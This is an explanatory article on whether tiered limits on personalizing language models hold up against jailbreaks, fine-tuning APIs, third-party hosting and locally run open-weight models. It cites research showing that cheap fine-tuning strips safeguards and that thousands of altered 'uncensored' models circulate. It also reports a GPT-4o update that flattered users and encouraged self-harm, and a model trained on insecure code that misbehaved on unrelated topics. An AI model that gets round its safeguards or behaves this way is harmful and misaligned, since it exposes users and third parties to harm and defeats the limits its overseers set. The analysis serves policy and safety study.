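# Can limits on AI personalization hold when users can fine-tune models or run them locally?

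## What are layered limits on personalization, and who sets each layer?

Personalizing a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, means adapting its style, knowledge or values to one user. A personalized model might give short answers because the user prefers them, remember a peanut allergy, or argue from the user's political views. Layered limits are rules on how far this adaptation may go. The law sets the outermost limits, the companies that supply the model set narrower ones within those, and the user may choose freely within the companies' limits.

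Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a policy framework in *Personalisation within bounds*, written soon after ChatGPT's launch, before the big public chatbots adapted to individuals. They argued that language models were already personalized, haphazardly, to people who did not resemble their users. Developers finish a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its answers and the model is trained toward the kind they prefer. The raters were few, typically under a hundred, and most lived in the United States. In one project they cite, five contractors supplied half of the data, and in another, about 20 workers supplied 80 percent. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Using each user's own feedback to shape the model instead would at least make the personalization deliberate.

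They worried little about models adapting to a user's taste in length or formality. The limits were meant to address their greater concern, which was models adapting to a user's values. A model that learned a user's prejudices would repeat those prejudices to him, many such models together could divide a society, and a malicious user could have his own model produce misogynistic comments in bulk.

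### Three tiers and a rule of precedence

Kirk and colleagues treat where the limits should lie as a normative question with two parts: which aspects of a model's behavior users may change, and how far they may change them. A rude or sarcastic model may be acceptable while a racist one is not. A model might take political sides, but only within liberal democratic values, which would rule out fascism.

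Three kinds of actor share the decisions. The model provider makes the model available to others, the application provider builds a product with it, such as a writing assistant or a chatbot, and the end-user types the requests. OpenAI is both model provider and application provider for ChatGPT. The rules are either restrictions or requirements. A restriction is something the model must not do, such as produce hate speech on request. A requirement is something it must do, such as follow a company's style guide or present several viewpoints on a contentious topic (the paper's example is whether to legalize cannabis).

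The tiers then divide the rules among the actors:

- Tier One consists of immutable restrictions on outputs that are very likely illegal under national or supranational law. The contents vary with the jurisdiction, but they include terrorist content, written child sexual abuse material and language that threatens physical violence or sexual assault. The model provider must implement them.
- Tier Two consists of optional restrictions and requirements, which reflect the values of whoever releases, controls or hosts the model. The model provider or the application provider can adopt them.
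- Tier Three consists of the user's own requirements for how the model should respond. Only the user can decide these, within what the two upper tiers leave open.

Under this definition, Tier One contains only restrictions, so an obligation to the public, such as presenting both sides of a dispute, can be part of the scheme only if a provider chooses to adopt it at Tier Two.

One rule holds the structure together: a policy in a lower tier may not violate a policy in a higher one, Tier One being the highest. If the model provider bars advice on making bombs at Tier One, an application provider cannot permit it at Tier Two, and a user cannot personalize her way to it at Tier Three. As a formula:

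O = T₁ ∩ T₂ ∩ A

Here T₁ is the set of answers that Tier One permits, T₂ is the set that Tier Two permits, A is the set that would satisfy the user's request, and O is the set the user can obtain. The symbol ∩ means overlap, so O contains only answers that belong to all three other sets. Kirk and colleagues state the rule in words, but the formula expresses it fully as long as each member of a set is a whole answer. A requirement to give several viewpoints then works like a restriction, because it removes every one-sided answer from T₂.

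The user controls only A, so she can move within the overlap of T₁ and T₂ but not outside it. The application provider is similarly constrained, because T₂ is the overlap of what it allows and what the model provider allows. Actors further upstream therefore have more power. A limit in a widely used model reaches every application that relies on that model. Kirk and colleagues see this as both an opportunity and a threat, and compare it to "stacked moderation", where app stores and hosting companies police the platforms that depend on them.

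The formula describes what is permitted. Kirk and colleagues call restrictions and requirements "normative ambitions" and add that whether anyone can implement them depends on the technology.

### One user, three requests

A user who wants a personal adviser might ask it to (a) speak bluntly and from within her religion, (b) never present opposing views on contested questions, although her app's provider requires it to present them, and (c) write threats of violence against a neighbor she names.

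Request (a) belongs to Tier Three. Bluntness is a matter of tone, and Kirk and colleagues would let users set tone freely because doing so makes the model more useful and creates few risks. But the religious standpoint is a value, and a provider could decide that its model takes no religious side, in which case Tier Two would block the request. This provider has no such rule, so the model can grant her request.

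Request (b) conflicts with Tier Two. One-sided advice on a contested question is lawful, or at least nowhere near the crimes that make up Tier One. Only a requirement that her provider chose to adopt rules it out, and another provider might have chosen differently. In the formula, A and T₂ have no answer in common on contested questions but overlap as before on everything else. If she asks whether divorce is ever right, she will get a blunt answer from within her faith, followed by the views of people who disagree. If she asks how to cook for a religious holiday, the requirement does not apply.

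Request (c) falls under Tier One, which explicitly includes threats of physical violence. Switching providers should make no difference, because every model provider in the jurisdiction has the same duty to block it.

These requests are easy to sort because they follow the paper's own examples, but others would be harder. Kirk and colleagues admit that they have not specified the principles for assigning a risk to a tier, except that anything already illegal must go into Tier One. What is illegal depends on where the user lives. Many European countries punish hate speech that American law protects, so the same request can fall into Tier One in those countries and Tier Two in the United States.

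### The 2024 version

A year later, the same four researchers published a revised version, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024), in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It kept the three tiers and the precedence rule but renamed most of the parts. Tier One became "formal regulatory bounds", with child abuse material and incitement to genocide as the examples. Tier Two became "discretionary organisational bounds". The part left to the user became the "Zone of Personalised Alignment".

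The new version also defines personalization mathematically. An ordinary language model assigns a probability to each next word w_t given the words before it, p(w_t | w_<t). A personalized model also conditions on the user, p(w_t | w_<t, U_i), where U_i is user i, so two people who type the same sentence can get different answers from the same model. Kirk and colleagues distinguish this from choosing a model that already suits one's community, which they compare to buying a suit off the rack instead of having one tailored. They concede that many of the risks are the same either way. This matters for limits on personalization because a user who dislikes her provider's rules can look for another provider without personalizing anything.

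The most substantial change is a third boundary. The Zone of Personalised Alignment is now the overlap of what is technically feasible, what is lawful and what the organization allows. In the notation above, the user obtains O = F ∩ T₁ ∩ T₂ ∩ A, where F is the set of answers the model can produce. F grows as models improve, so a law can forbid something that no model can yet do. Kirk and colleagues give the example of dangerous content in a language that the model handles badly.

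The 2024 version is also more explicit that Tier Two varies. One developer may allow far-left or far-right personalization while another permits only centrist positions, and "developer communities" count as organizations alongside companies. But its discussion of bounds no longer distinguishes restrictions from requirements. The 2024 tiers describe only what a model may not produce, and they don't explicitly cover a duty to show opposing views, like the one behind request (b). The 2023 vocabulary is therefore more useful here.

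### How OpenAI and Anthropic layer their rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, is probably the closest commercial equivalent to the framework. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the newest edition, dated 29 October 2026, as a reorganization around underlying values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them; developers direct their applications within those boundaries; and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

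OpenAI's mechanism is a ranking of instructions called the chain of command. Every rule in the Spec and every instruction in a conversation has an authority level, and when two of them conflict the model should follow the higher one. OpenAI revised the order in September 2025 to root, system, developer, user, guideline, according to its *Model Release Notes*. "Developer" means roughly what Kirk and colleagues mean by an application provider.

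What matters most for personalization is which of these rules a user can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post from March, divides them in two:

- Hard rules sit at the root or system level, and neither developers nor users can override them. They are mostly prohibitions, aimed at catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the chain of command itself.
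- Defaults are starting points that apply until somebody asks for something else. Guideline-level defaults, such as tone, can shift with the drift of a conversation. User-level defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity, give way only to an explicit instruction.

A hard rule forbids the model from helping a user with a bomb. But if a user asks the model to insult him for fun, it should generally do so, because the rule against abuse is a default that the user can override.

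The October revision seems to have left this division alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the new document similar to the old one, both philosophically and practically. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports some changes that affect personalization. OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, because style should follow each user's preferences, and added a section on using memory and personalization in proportion and with respect for privacy. Users and developers may explicitly ask the model to adopt a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want this from what it thinks they would like to hear.

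Under these rules, the user with three requests would get (a), because blunt tone is a guideline-level matter and she may explicitly ask for a religious perspective. The hard rules on physical harm and lawbreaking would block (c). OpenAI departs from the 2023 scheme on (b). Kirk and colleagues used the requirement to show opposing views as an example of a guardrail that personalization must respect, but OpenAI treats objectivity as a user-level default, so she could turn it off by saying so plainly. The requirement would bind her only if her app's developer had written it into the app's instructions, since developers outrank users.

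The larger difference is who sets limits on society's behalf. In the 2023 framework, legislators and courts determine what Tier One contains, and the model provider carries it out. OpenAI's hard rules incorporate some of that law, but OpenAI writes all of them and puts its own judgments at the same level. In October 2025, it added a root-level section that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. That rule may be wise, but it reflects a company's view of what is good for people, and in the framework it would presumably sit in Tier Two. A developer therefore cannot tell from a rule's root-level rank whether it comes from the law or from OpenAI's own judgment.

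OpenAI argues that if it trained models to obey or disobey according to its own view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", so it says it limits intellectual freedom only where it believes a rule is necessary for the whole range of developers and users. It takes public comments and has drawn on a consultation process called Collective Alignment. Still, people inside the company approve the final text and can change it at any time, and OpenAI updated the Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. The contrast with the 2023 scheme is limited, though, because somebody has to turn a statute about threats into a rule that a model can follow, and Kirk and colleagues also give that job to the model provider.

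Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a comparable document called a constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* noted the resemblance when the October Spec came out. In the January 2026 constitution, Anthropic lets the businesses that build on Claude, which it calls operators, adjust the model's default behavior within limits that Anthropic sets. Users can adjust it further within what the operator allows. This is effectively the precedence rule of 2023. A short list of hard constraints, covering weapons capable of mass casualties and child sexual abuse material among other things, applies to everyone. Much of the rest sets out values and relies on the model's judgment to apply them. Anthropic also includes protections for users that an operator cannot switch off. For example, Claude should not deny being an AI to a person who sincerely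 asks. Kirk and colleagues wrote about protecting society from the user's choices, and less about protecting the user from the application provider. Anthropic is in the same position as OpenAI on who speaks for society, because it writes the top layer itself.

Both documents describe intended behavior. OpenAI said in October that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, CNA reported. The company has long presented the Spec as one layer of protection alongside usage policies, monitoring and enforcement.

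### Hosted models, open weights and ways of changing a model

Those additional layers exist only when a company runs the model.

A hosted model runs on a company's servers. Users reach it through an app or a website, and developers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how it responds, stay with the company, so every request passes through equipment that the company controls and can monitor.

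An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Small ones run on a good home computer, but large ones need rented or specialized machines. OpenAI, which also offers hosted models, released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 for teams that want to run and customize models on their own infrastructure. An open-weight model isn't necessarily open source, because the developer may keep the training data and code private.

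Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behavior. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical text so that it answers clinical questions better. This changes the model's weights, so the new behavior persists from one conversation to the next. Developers use the same method to teach a model to keep to their limits in the first place.

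A fine-tuning API lets customers fine-tune a hosted model without receiving its weights. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on its own servers, and the customer gets access to the altered version. In a 2024 article, Kirk and colleagues count OpenAI's launch of its fine-tuning API as the company's first big step toward personalization, followed by custom assistants and a ChatGPT that remembers past conversations.

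A jailbreak is input that gets a model to break its rules without changing the model's weights. It can work on both hosted and open-weight models. The next user still faces the same safeguards, meaning any technical measures that keep a model or service within a limit. An instruction such as "be blunt" is not a jailbreak, because the provider permits it.

The 2023 framework from Kirk and colleagues fits hosted models best, as they recognized. Their list of actors mentions end-users who work directly with an open model only as a rare exception. They write in section 5.2 that enforcement "will always be imperfect". One reason is that a personalized model keeps changing with its user's feedback and differs from one user to the next, so an auditor who has checked one version has not checked the others. Another is that the framework gives most of the work to model and application providers, and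 depends on them acting in good faith or on regulators making them do so.

The last and most damaging reason, they note, is that with models such as Meta's LLaMA openly released, anyone with enough technical skill and computing power could hypothetically create and host a personalized system. The 2024 article describes open models as cheap and close to the state of the art, and has no section on enforcement. Someone who hosts her own model is model provider, application provider and end-user at once, so she writes her own Tier Two. The law behind Tier One still applies to her, but the person responsible for building it into the model is now the same person who wants the threats written.

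## Which limits survive when a user jailbreaks, fine-tunes or runs a model locally?

A user who runs a model at home escapes more of the upper tiers than one who talks a chatbot out of its rules. How much she escapes depends on where each limit physically sits, and a provider has five places to put one:

- Behavior trained into the weights. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of refusing some requests and answering others with care, and the resulting habits travel with the model file.
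- Standing instructions. The provider or the app's developer places text ahead of every conversation, usually where the user cannot see it.
- Filters. Separate programs check the requests going in and the answers coming out, and block some of them.
- Account monitoring and suspension. The provider looks for patterns of abuse and cuts off the people responsible.
- Terms of use. The user agrees to a contract, which blocks no answer but gives the provider grounds to act against her.

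Only trained-in behavior is part of the model file. Instructions, filters and monitoring depend on whoever operates the model. A license can attach terms of use to the weights, but it doesn't stop the model from answering.

When monitoring on OpenAI's own service flags a possible violation, the company may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and in clear cases it may block that person from the model, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*. Apps that use OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, so OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole app. OpenAI currently names suspicious activity in biology or chemistry as a reason to block someone this way.

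### Jailbreaking a hosted model

A jailbreak bypasses some of the five mechanisms for one conversation but removes none of them. The company still receives every request, so it can notice when a technique is spreading and adjust its filters or retrain the model.

Hosting also lets a company withdraw a bad version, because users don't have their own copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version.

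Official testing suggests that hosted safeguards have become harder to defeat, though mostly in one domain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025. It draws on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI says it found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But its experts needed 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier.

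In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) of the institute reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took about 10 minutes. The industry association techUK also says, in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, that the significant progress was mainly in biological misuse and that the improvement was uneven. The UK government adds, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that protection varies from company to company.

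Davies found that a model's general capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes improvements in resistance to engineering investment. Providers have strengthened safeguards in the areas where they chose to invest, starting with biological weapons.

This is only slightly reassuring for limits on personalization. A rule against hateful role-play falls under "other harmful content", where safeguards failed in ten minutes. AISI tested harmful requests, so we can't infer from its figures how long a requirement to present several viewpoints would hold. The figures also measure how long an expert needs to discover a jailbreak, which most users never have to do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary users as people who rely on published jailbreaks and other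 ready-made tools. Until the provider blocks it, a jailbreak that took seven hours to find may take the next person a minute to copy.

### Using a fine-tuning API

A model that a customer fine-tunes through a company's API stays behind the company's filters and monitoring, but it may lose the habits the developer trained into it.

People fine-tuned models for political personalization very early. In January 2023, David Rozado, who studies political bias in language models, gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and 14 of them classified its answers as left-leaning. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) describes how he used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to make RightWingGPT, a model with the opposite leanings, designed to favor traditional family values, low taxes, free markets and a strong military. He trained it on several hundred hand-picked answers and expanded the set by having another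 model rephrase the questions. The computing for trials, training and testing cost less than $300.

RightWingGPT consistently gave right-of-center answers on political tests that Rozado had kept out of its training. He built it from an OpenAI model that shared a recent common ancestor with ChatGPT, not from ChatGPT itself, and only a few people he selected tried it in a private demonstration. Still, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* reports that in a later experiment he moved language models to chosen regions of the political spectrum, again with little data and computing.

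Rozado wanted to show how cheaply someone could build an echo chamber, and he argued that AI systems should stay largely neutral on questions where people legitimately disagree. In his account, he mentions no safety check on the training data or the finished model.

Later in 2023, Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning could also remove safeguards. They pointed out that providers had designed their protections for when someone uses a model, not for when a customer retrains it. In a brief on the same research, Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) reported that a very small amount of harmful data and less than a dollar in fees were enough to compromise the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The altered model then complied with a wide range of harmful requests that had not appeared in its training.

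Providers now check fine-tuning both before and after training. OpenAI first screens the customer's file. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes the company's rejection message, which gives the reason as too many examples that violate its usage policies or an attempt to produce outputs that do. The customer insists that the data were harmless and that the older GPT-3.5 had accepted them. This is one person's account, but it illustrates how strict screening can turn away people who only want a better translator.

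OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 safety categories in which OpenAI tests a model after fine-tuning, including hate, threats, self-harm, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category caused the problem.

All 13 categories are restrictions, so a fine-tuned model could drop a requirement, such as presenting several viewpoints on a contentious topic, and still pass. The category closest to politics is "propaganda", which OpenAI defines as praise or assistance for ideology that violates its policies. A model trained to praise a violent extremist movement would presumably fail, but a second RightWingGPT or a left-wing counterpart would presumably pass.

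Whether a customer can still use this route depends increasingly on the company:

- OpenAI is closing its self-serve platform in stages, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. On 7 May 2026 it shut out organizations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Its guide to supervised fine-tuning offers only three models, all from the GPT-4.1 family. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the models underneath them.
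- Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning on its Azure cloud, described checks much like OpenAI's in documentation from March 2025. A job fails if its training data contain harmful content above a set severity, and Microsoft evaluates the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.
- Google still offers fine-tuning for its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as an example. The steps for creating a job include an optional evaluation but no safety check, though Google may run checks that it does not list there.
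- Anthropic opened this route only narrowly. In AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), Amazon's cloud business called its Bedrock platform the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude models, and the model on offer was Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's most compact. AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives 10 March 2026 as the date when that model entered a "legacy" state, which rules out new fine-tuning jobs, and 10 September as the end of its service.

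OpenAI gave no safety reason for the withdrawal in its notices. The withdrawal may push customers who want deep customization toward open-weight models, which they can train without anyone screening the data or the result.

### How harmless fine-tuning can remove a limit by accident

A user can also lose safeguards without trying to remove them. The explanation starts with the difference between what a model knows or can do (its capability) and how it tends to behave (its propensity).

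A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, when it learns from trillions of words and word fragments. After that, the developer usually teaches it when to refuse, using far fewer examples. This later training changes how the model uses its knowledge but removes little of it, so a model that declines to write a threatening letter still retains the knowledge needed to write one.

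Casper and colleagues note that developers struggle to remove or substantially change knowledge once a model has absorbed it. Behavioral tendencies, or propensities, are much easier to shift. In Stanford HAI's interpretation, harmful fine-tuning seemed to remove the guardrails that had covered undesirable behavior rather than add new undesirable behavior. According to Casper and colleagues, current studies suggest that filtering whole scientific domains out of the pretraining data can give durable protection, but filtering aimed at simpler propensities, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not. A political slant seems more like a propensity than a body of knowledge, which would help explain why Rozado could shift one for $300.

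A shop that fine-tunes a model on thousands of polite answers to customers' questions may weaken some of the model's refusals without intending to. The model complies in every example, so training adjusts the weights to fit those answers, and nothing in the examples preserves the old refusals.

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmful data degraded models' safeguards, and that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets did too, though to a lesser extent. They concluded that even impeccable initial safety training may not last through customization.

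*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) again found that fine-tuning made models less safe. It also found that safety evaluations of fine-tuned models gave inconsistent results, which makes it hard to say how much safety is lost in a given case. The paper describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code and found that it then misbehaved on unrelated subjects. Insecure code is not harmless training data, but the experiment shows that narrow training can affect a model's behavior well beyond the topic it was trained on.

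Detection of harmful fine-tuning is also incomplete. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) presents an automated auditor that helps providers identify customers who fine-tune with bad intentions, but the auditor still had difficulty detecting subtle, unintended damage from benign fine-tuning. In 2026, Tse and colleagues still listed accidental degradation among the risks of open-weight models.

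A pass mark is a crude way to check fine-tuned models. OpenAI blocks a model when its failures in a category exceed a threshold, so one that has become somewhat less safe can still be deployed if it stays below that threshold. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations. People who fine-tune open-weight models must arrange any testing themselves.

If the user from the earlier example fine-tunes a model on hundreds of blunt religious answers, it might become the adviser she wanted and also, without her noticing, become more likely to write threats.

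### Using an open-weight model on someone else's server

A user without a powerful computer can still use an open-weight model by paying a company to supply the computing power. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of company. Dedicated model hosts, such as Together, run the model themselves and sell access to it. General cloud platforms, such as Microsoft Azure, rent out computers on which customers can run whatever they like.

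By default, a model's developer does not see how the model is used on a dedicated model host or a general cloud service. A dedicated host knows which models it is running, so it can monitor requests, apply filters and close accounts. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with hosts to do this. A general cloud company knows who is renting the machine but may not know that it is running a language model.

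A dedicated host can therefore restore most of the mechanisms of a hosted model, but it chooses which ones, so one host might add strict filters and another none. This fits the three-tier framework, because Kirk and colleagues assigned Tier Two to whoever releases, controls or hosts a model. The host's rules are Tier Two rules even when they are looser than the developer intended.

Repairs depend on the host too. If the developer publishes a corrected version, the host can switch all its customers to it. But Tse and colleagues stress that such fixes work only where the people downstream choose to adopt them. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone by itself, while the developer of an open-weight model has to persuade each host separately.

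### Running a model locally

Once the model runs on the user's own machine, trained-in behavior is the only safeguard she can't simply leave out. The developer may supply filters with the weights, and Casper and colleagues consider these valuable, but anyone who has the model can trivially disable them. The user writes the standing instructions herself, no company sees her requests, and she has no account to suspend. A license may forbid certain uses, but malicious users can easily ignore it, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that developers have trouble enforcing such terms.

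An unaltered open-weight model run locally still tends to refuse the requests its developer trained it to refuse. But Davies estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and local users can keep trying without risking the loss of an account. They can also fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

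Most users would not have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can do this and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download and run. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Size still provides some protection, because the largest open-weight models require computing power and expertise that few people have. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

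A developer cannot repair a copy it does not control. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads when they wrote. OpenAI could publish a better version or ask the main download sites to remove the old one, but it could not recall the copies people already had.

Many people want open weights because of these same properties. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines because no outside company processes the requests. Kapoor and colleagues also count it as a benefit that open models let more people define acceptable behavior, which developers of closed models decide alone. So losing Tier Two isn't always a failure, but whoever wrote the limit can't rely on it.

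### The four routes compared

The third route in the table is based on a dedicated host. Running a model on a rented general-purpose computer is much like running it locally, except that the cloud company's terms still apply and the company can close the account.

| | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Fine-tuning API | Open weights on a host's server | Open weights run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
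| Trained-in behavior | Unchanged, but bypassed in that conversation | May weaken, on purpose or by accident | Remains unless the host serves an altered version | Remains until the user alters the model or downloads an altered version |
| Standing instructions | Remain, but the model may disregard them | The customer writes her own | The host or the app's developer writes them | The user writes them |
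| Filters | Remain | Remain; OpenAI and Microsoft also check the data and the finished model | Only if the host adds them | The user can switch them off |
| Monitoring and suspension | By the provider | By the provider | By the host, if it chooses | None |
| Terms of use | The provider's | The provider's | The host's, plus the model's license | The license alone |
| Who can see the use | The provider | The provider | The host, but not the developer by default | Only the user |
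| Repair afterwards | The provider can fix the model for everyone | The provider can block or retire the altered copy | The host can, if it adopts the fix | The developer can fix new copies, not existing ones |

The three requests from the earlier example have very different outcomes. Her provider allows (a), the blunt religious adviser, so she doesn't need to jailbreak, fine-tune or run a model locally to get it. Fine-tuning could make the adviser's manner permanent, but it might accidentally damage other safeguards.

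Request (b), for advice that never presents opposing views, conflicts with a requirement that her app's provider imposed. If the provider put that requirement in the standing instructions, a jailbreak might suppress it for one conversation. She could also leave the app and use an API directly. She would then write the standing instructions herself, so the requirement would be gone before she had trained anything. OpenAI's tests of fine-tuned models would not restore it, because they check for harmful content, not balance. A dedicated host could impose a similar requirement, but she could then choose another host. On her own computer, the only remaining limit is any habit of balance the developer trained into the model, and a plain instruction may be enough to override it.

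Request (c), for threats against her neighbor, meets much more resistance. On a hosted model, she has to get past the trained-in refusal and any filters, and even if she succeeds, the provider can still notice and suspend her. Fine-tuning through OpenAI would not easily get around these limits, because threatening harassment is one of the 13 categories in which the company tests the finished model. A host may or may not have filters that catch the request. At home, an unaltered model will probably refuse, but she can download one that somebody else has altered. That model can write the threats without any company seeing them, and the law is the only part of Tier One that still applies to her.

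## How many users leave the limits behind, and how much does it matter?

Nobody knows how many people have left the upper tiers, partly because people leave to different degrees. Someone who runs an altered model at home has left more tiers behind than someone who runs an unaltered one, and someone who jailbreaks a chatbot may be back within the rules an hour later. Researchers have not counted any of these groups directly, but their counts of models, downloads and tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) give a rough idea of the scale.

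### Altered models and their downloads

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for names and descriptions that suggest someone has removed a model's safeguards. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 model pages from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million tracked downloads.

Sokhansanj also tested whether such models match their labels by giving 20 of them 50 unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation and criminal instruction. The altered models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, compared with 19.2 percent for a group of unaltered models. Small altered models sometimes complied as readily as much larger ones. The labels are mostly accurate, although the test measured how often the models complied, not whether their answers would have been useful to a criminal.

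The 43.1 million downloads are much harder to interpret. Hugging Face publishes no count of downloads per user, so a hobbyist who tries ten models adds ten to the total, and a rented computer that downloads a fresh copy whenever it starts adds one each time. The search terms included "roleplay", so the total may also include models that someone tuned for fiction without changing their refusals. Other errors make the total too low. Sokhansanj had no download figures for 837 of the pages, and Hugging Face can't count copies that people get from other sites or from each other.

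Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an unaltered model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 38.4 million downloads by itself, nearly as many as all the altered models together. If every download of an altered model had come from a different person, those people would equal 3.6 percent of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI cited in September 2026. The true share is probably much lower, because the downloads accumulated over several years and many must be repeats.

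The number of altered models has grown quickly since then. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) found 3,471 original altered models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 copies that other people had repackaged, mostly by compressing them to run on ordinary computers. These totals are not comparable with Sokhansanj's because the two searches used different terms and sorted the results differently. But in 10a Labs' own data, releases of original altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338 a month after November 2025, when software that automates the work caught on. According to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

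An increase in altered models does not necessarily mean an increase in users. Of the people who produced altered models, 61 percent published only one, and many of those models may have had hardly any users. The number of applications built on altered models is a better sign of demand. 10a Labs found 1,643 of these applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Developers were adding about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth started before the jump in altered models and coincided with easier ways of installing them, so ease of installation seems to have mattered more than the number of models available.

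General chatbots made up 37 percent of the applications, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing software made up 16 percent each. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning for purposes such as hacking or fraud, and the rest as ambiguous. Most of these projects look small. Together they had a little over 11,600 "stars", GitHub's version of a bookmark, or an average of about seven each.

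### How much use goes to open-weight models

Most people who use open-weight models don't use altered ones. The best data on open-weight users as a whole come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by employees of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analyzed 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic.

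*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses more detailed OpenRouter data that runs into April 2026. In the week of 13 April, open-weight models accounted for 48.4 percent of tokens and 45.2 percent of requests but only 15.3 percent of spending, because they are cheap.

The open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens depends as much on who uses the service as on what people in general prefer, so its rise from a third to nearly a half in a few months doesn't necessarily show a migration. The share was 84.4 percent in the first week of January 2024, when OpenRouter handled only 11.4 billion tokens, compared with 15.6 trillion in the last week of the data. Borri and colleagues estimate that the service carries about 2 percent of the world's language-model traffic and say that it probably overrepresents developers and sophisticated users. If about half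 of that traffic goes to open-weight models, open-weight use through OpenRouter accounts for roughly 1 percent of all tokens worldwide. Other hosts and home computers add an unknown amount.

Tokens are also a poor guide to the number of people. By the end of the period, about half of OpenRouter's tokens came from requests in which a model called an outside tool, which is more typical of software working through a task than of a person chatting. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives a later figure of 58 trillion tokens a week for OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026, of which the closed models of the top American laboratories handled 13.2 trillion. The remaining 44.8 trillion isn't an open-weight share because it includes other companies' closed models.

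OpenRouter's customers have mostly switched from one set of rules to another, which matters more for limits on personalization. When Sokhansanj looked at OpenRouter's catalog in October 2025, only one of its 529 models was uncensored.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play accounted for about 52 percent of open-weight tokens and programming for 15 to 20 percent. Role-play is a fairly pure form of personalization, because the user gives the model a character and often a relationship to the user. The researchers suggest that open-weight models are popular for role-play because content filters constrain them less.

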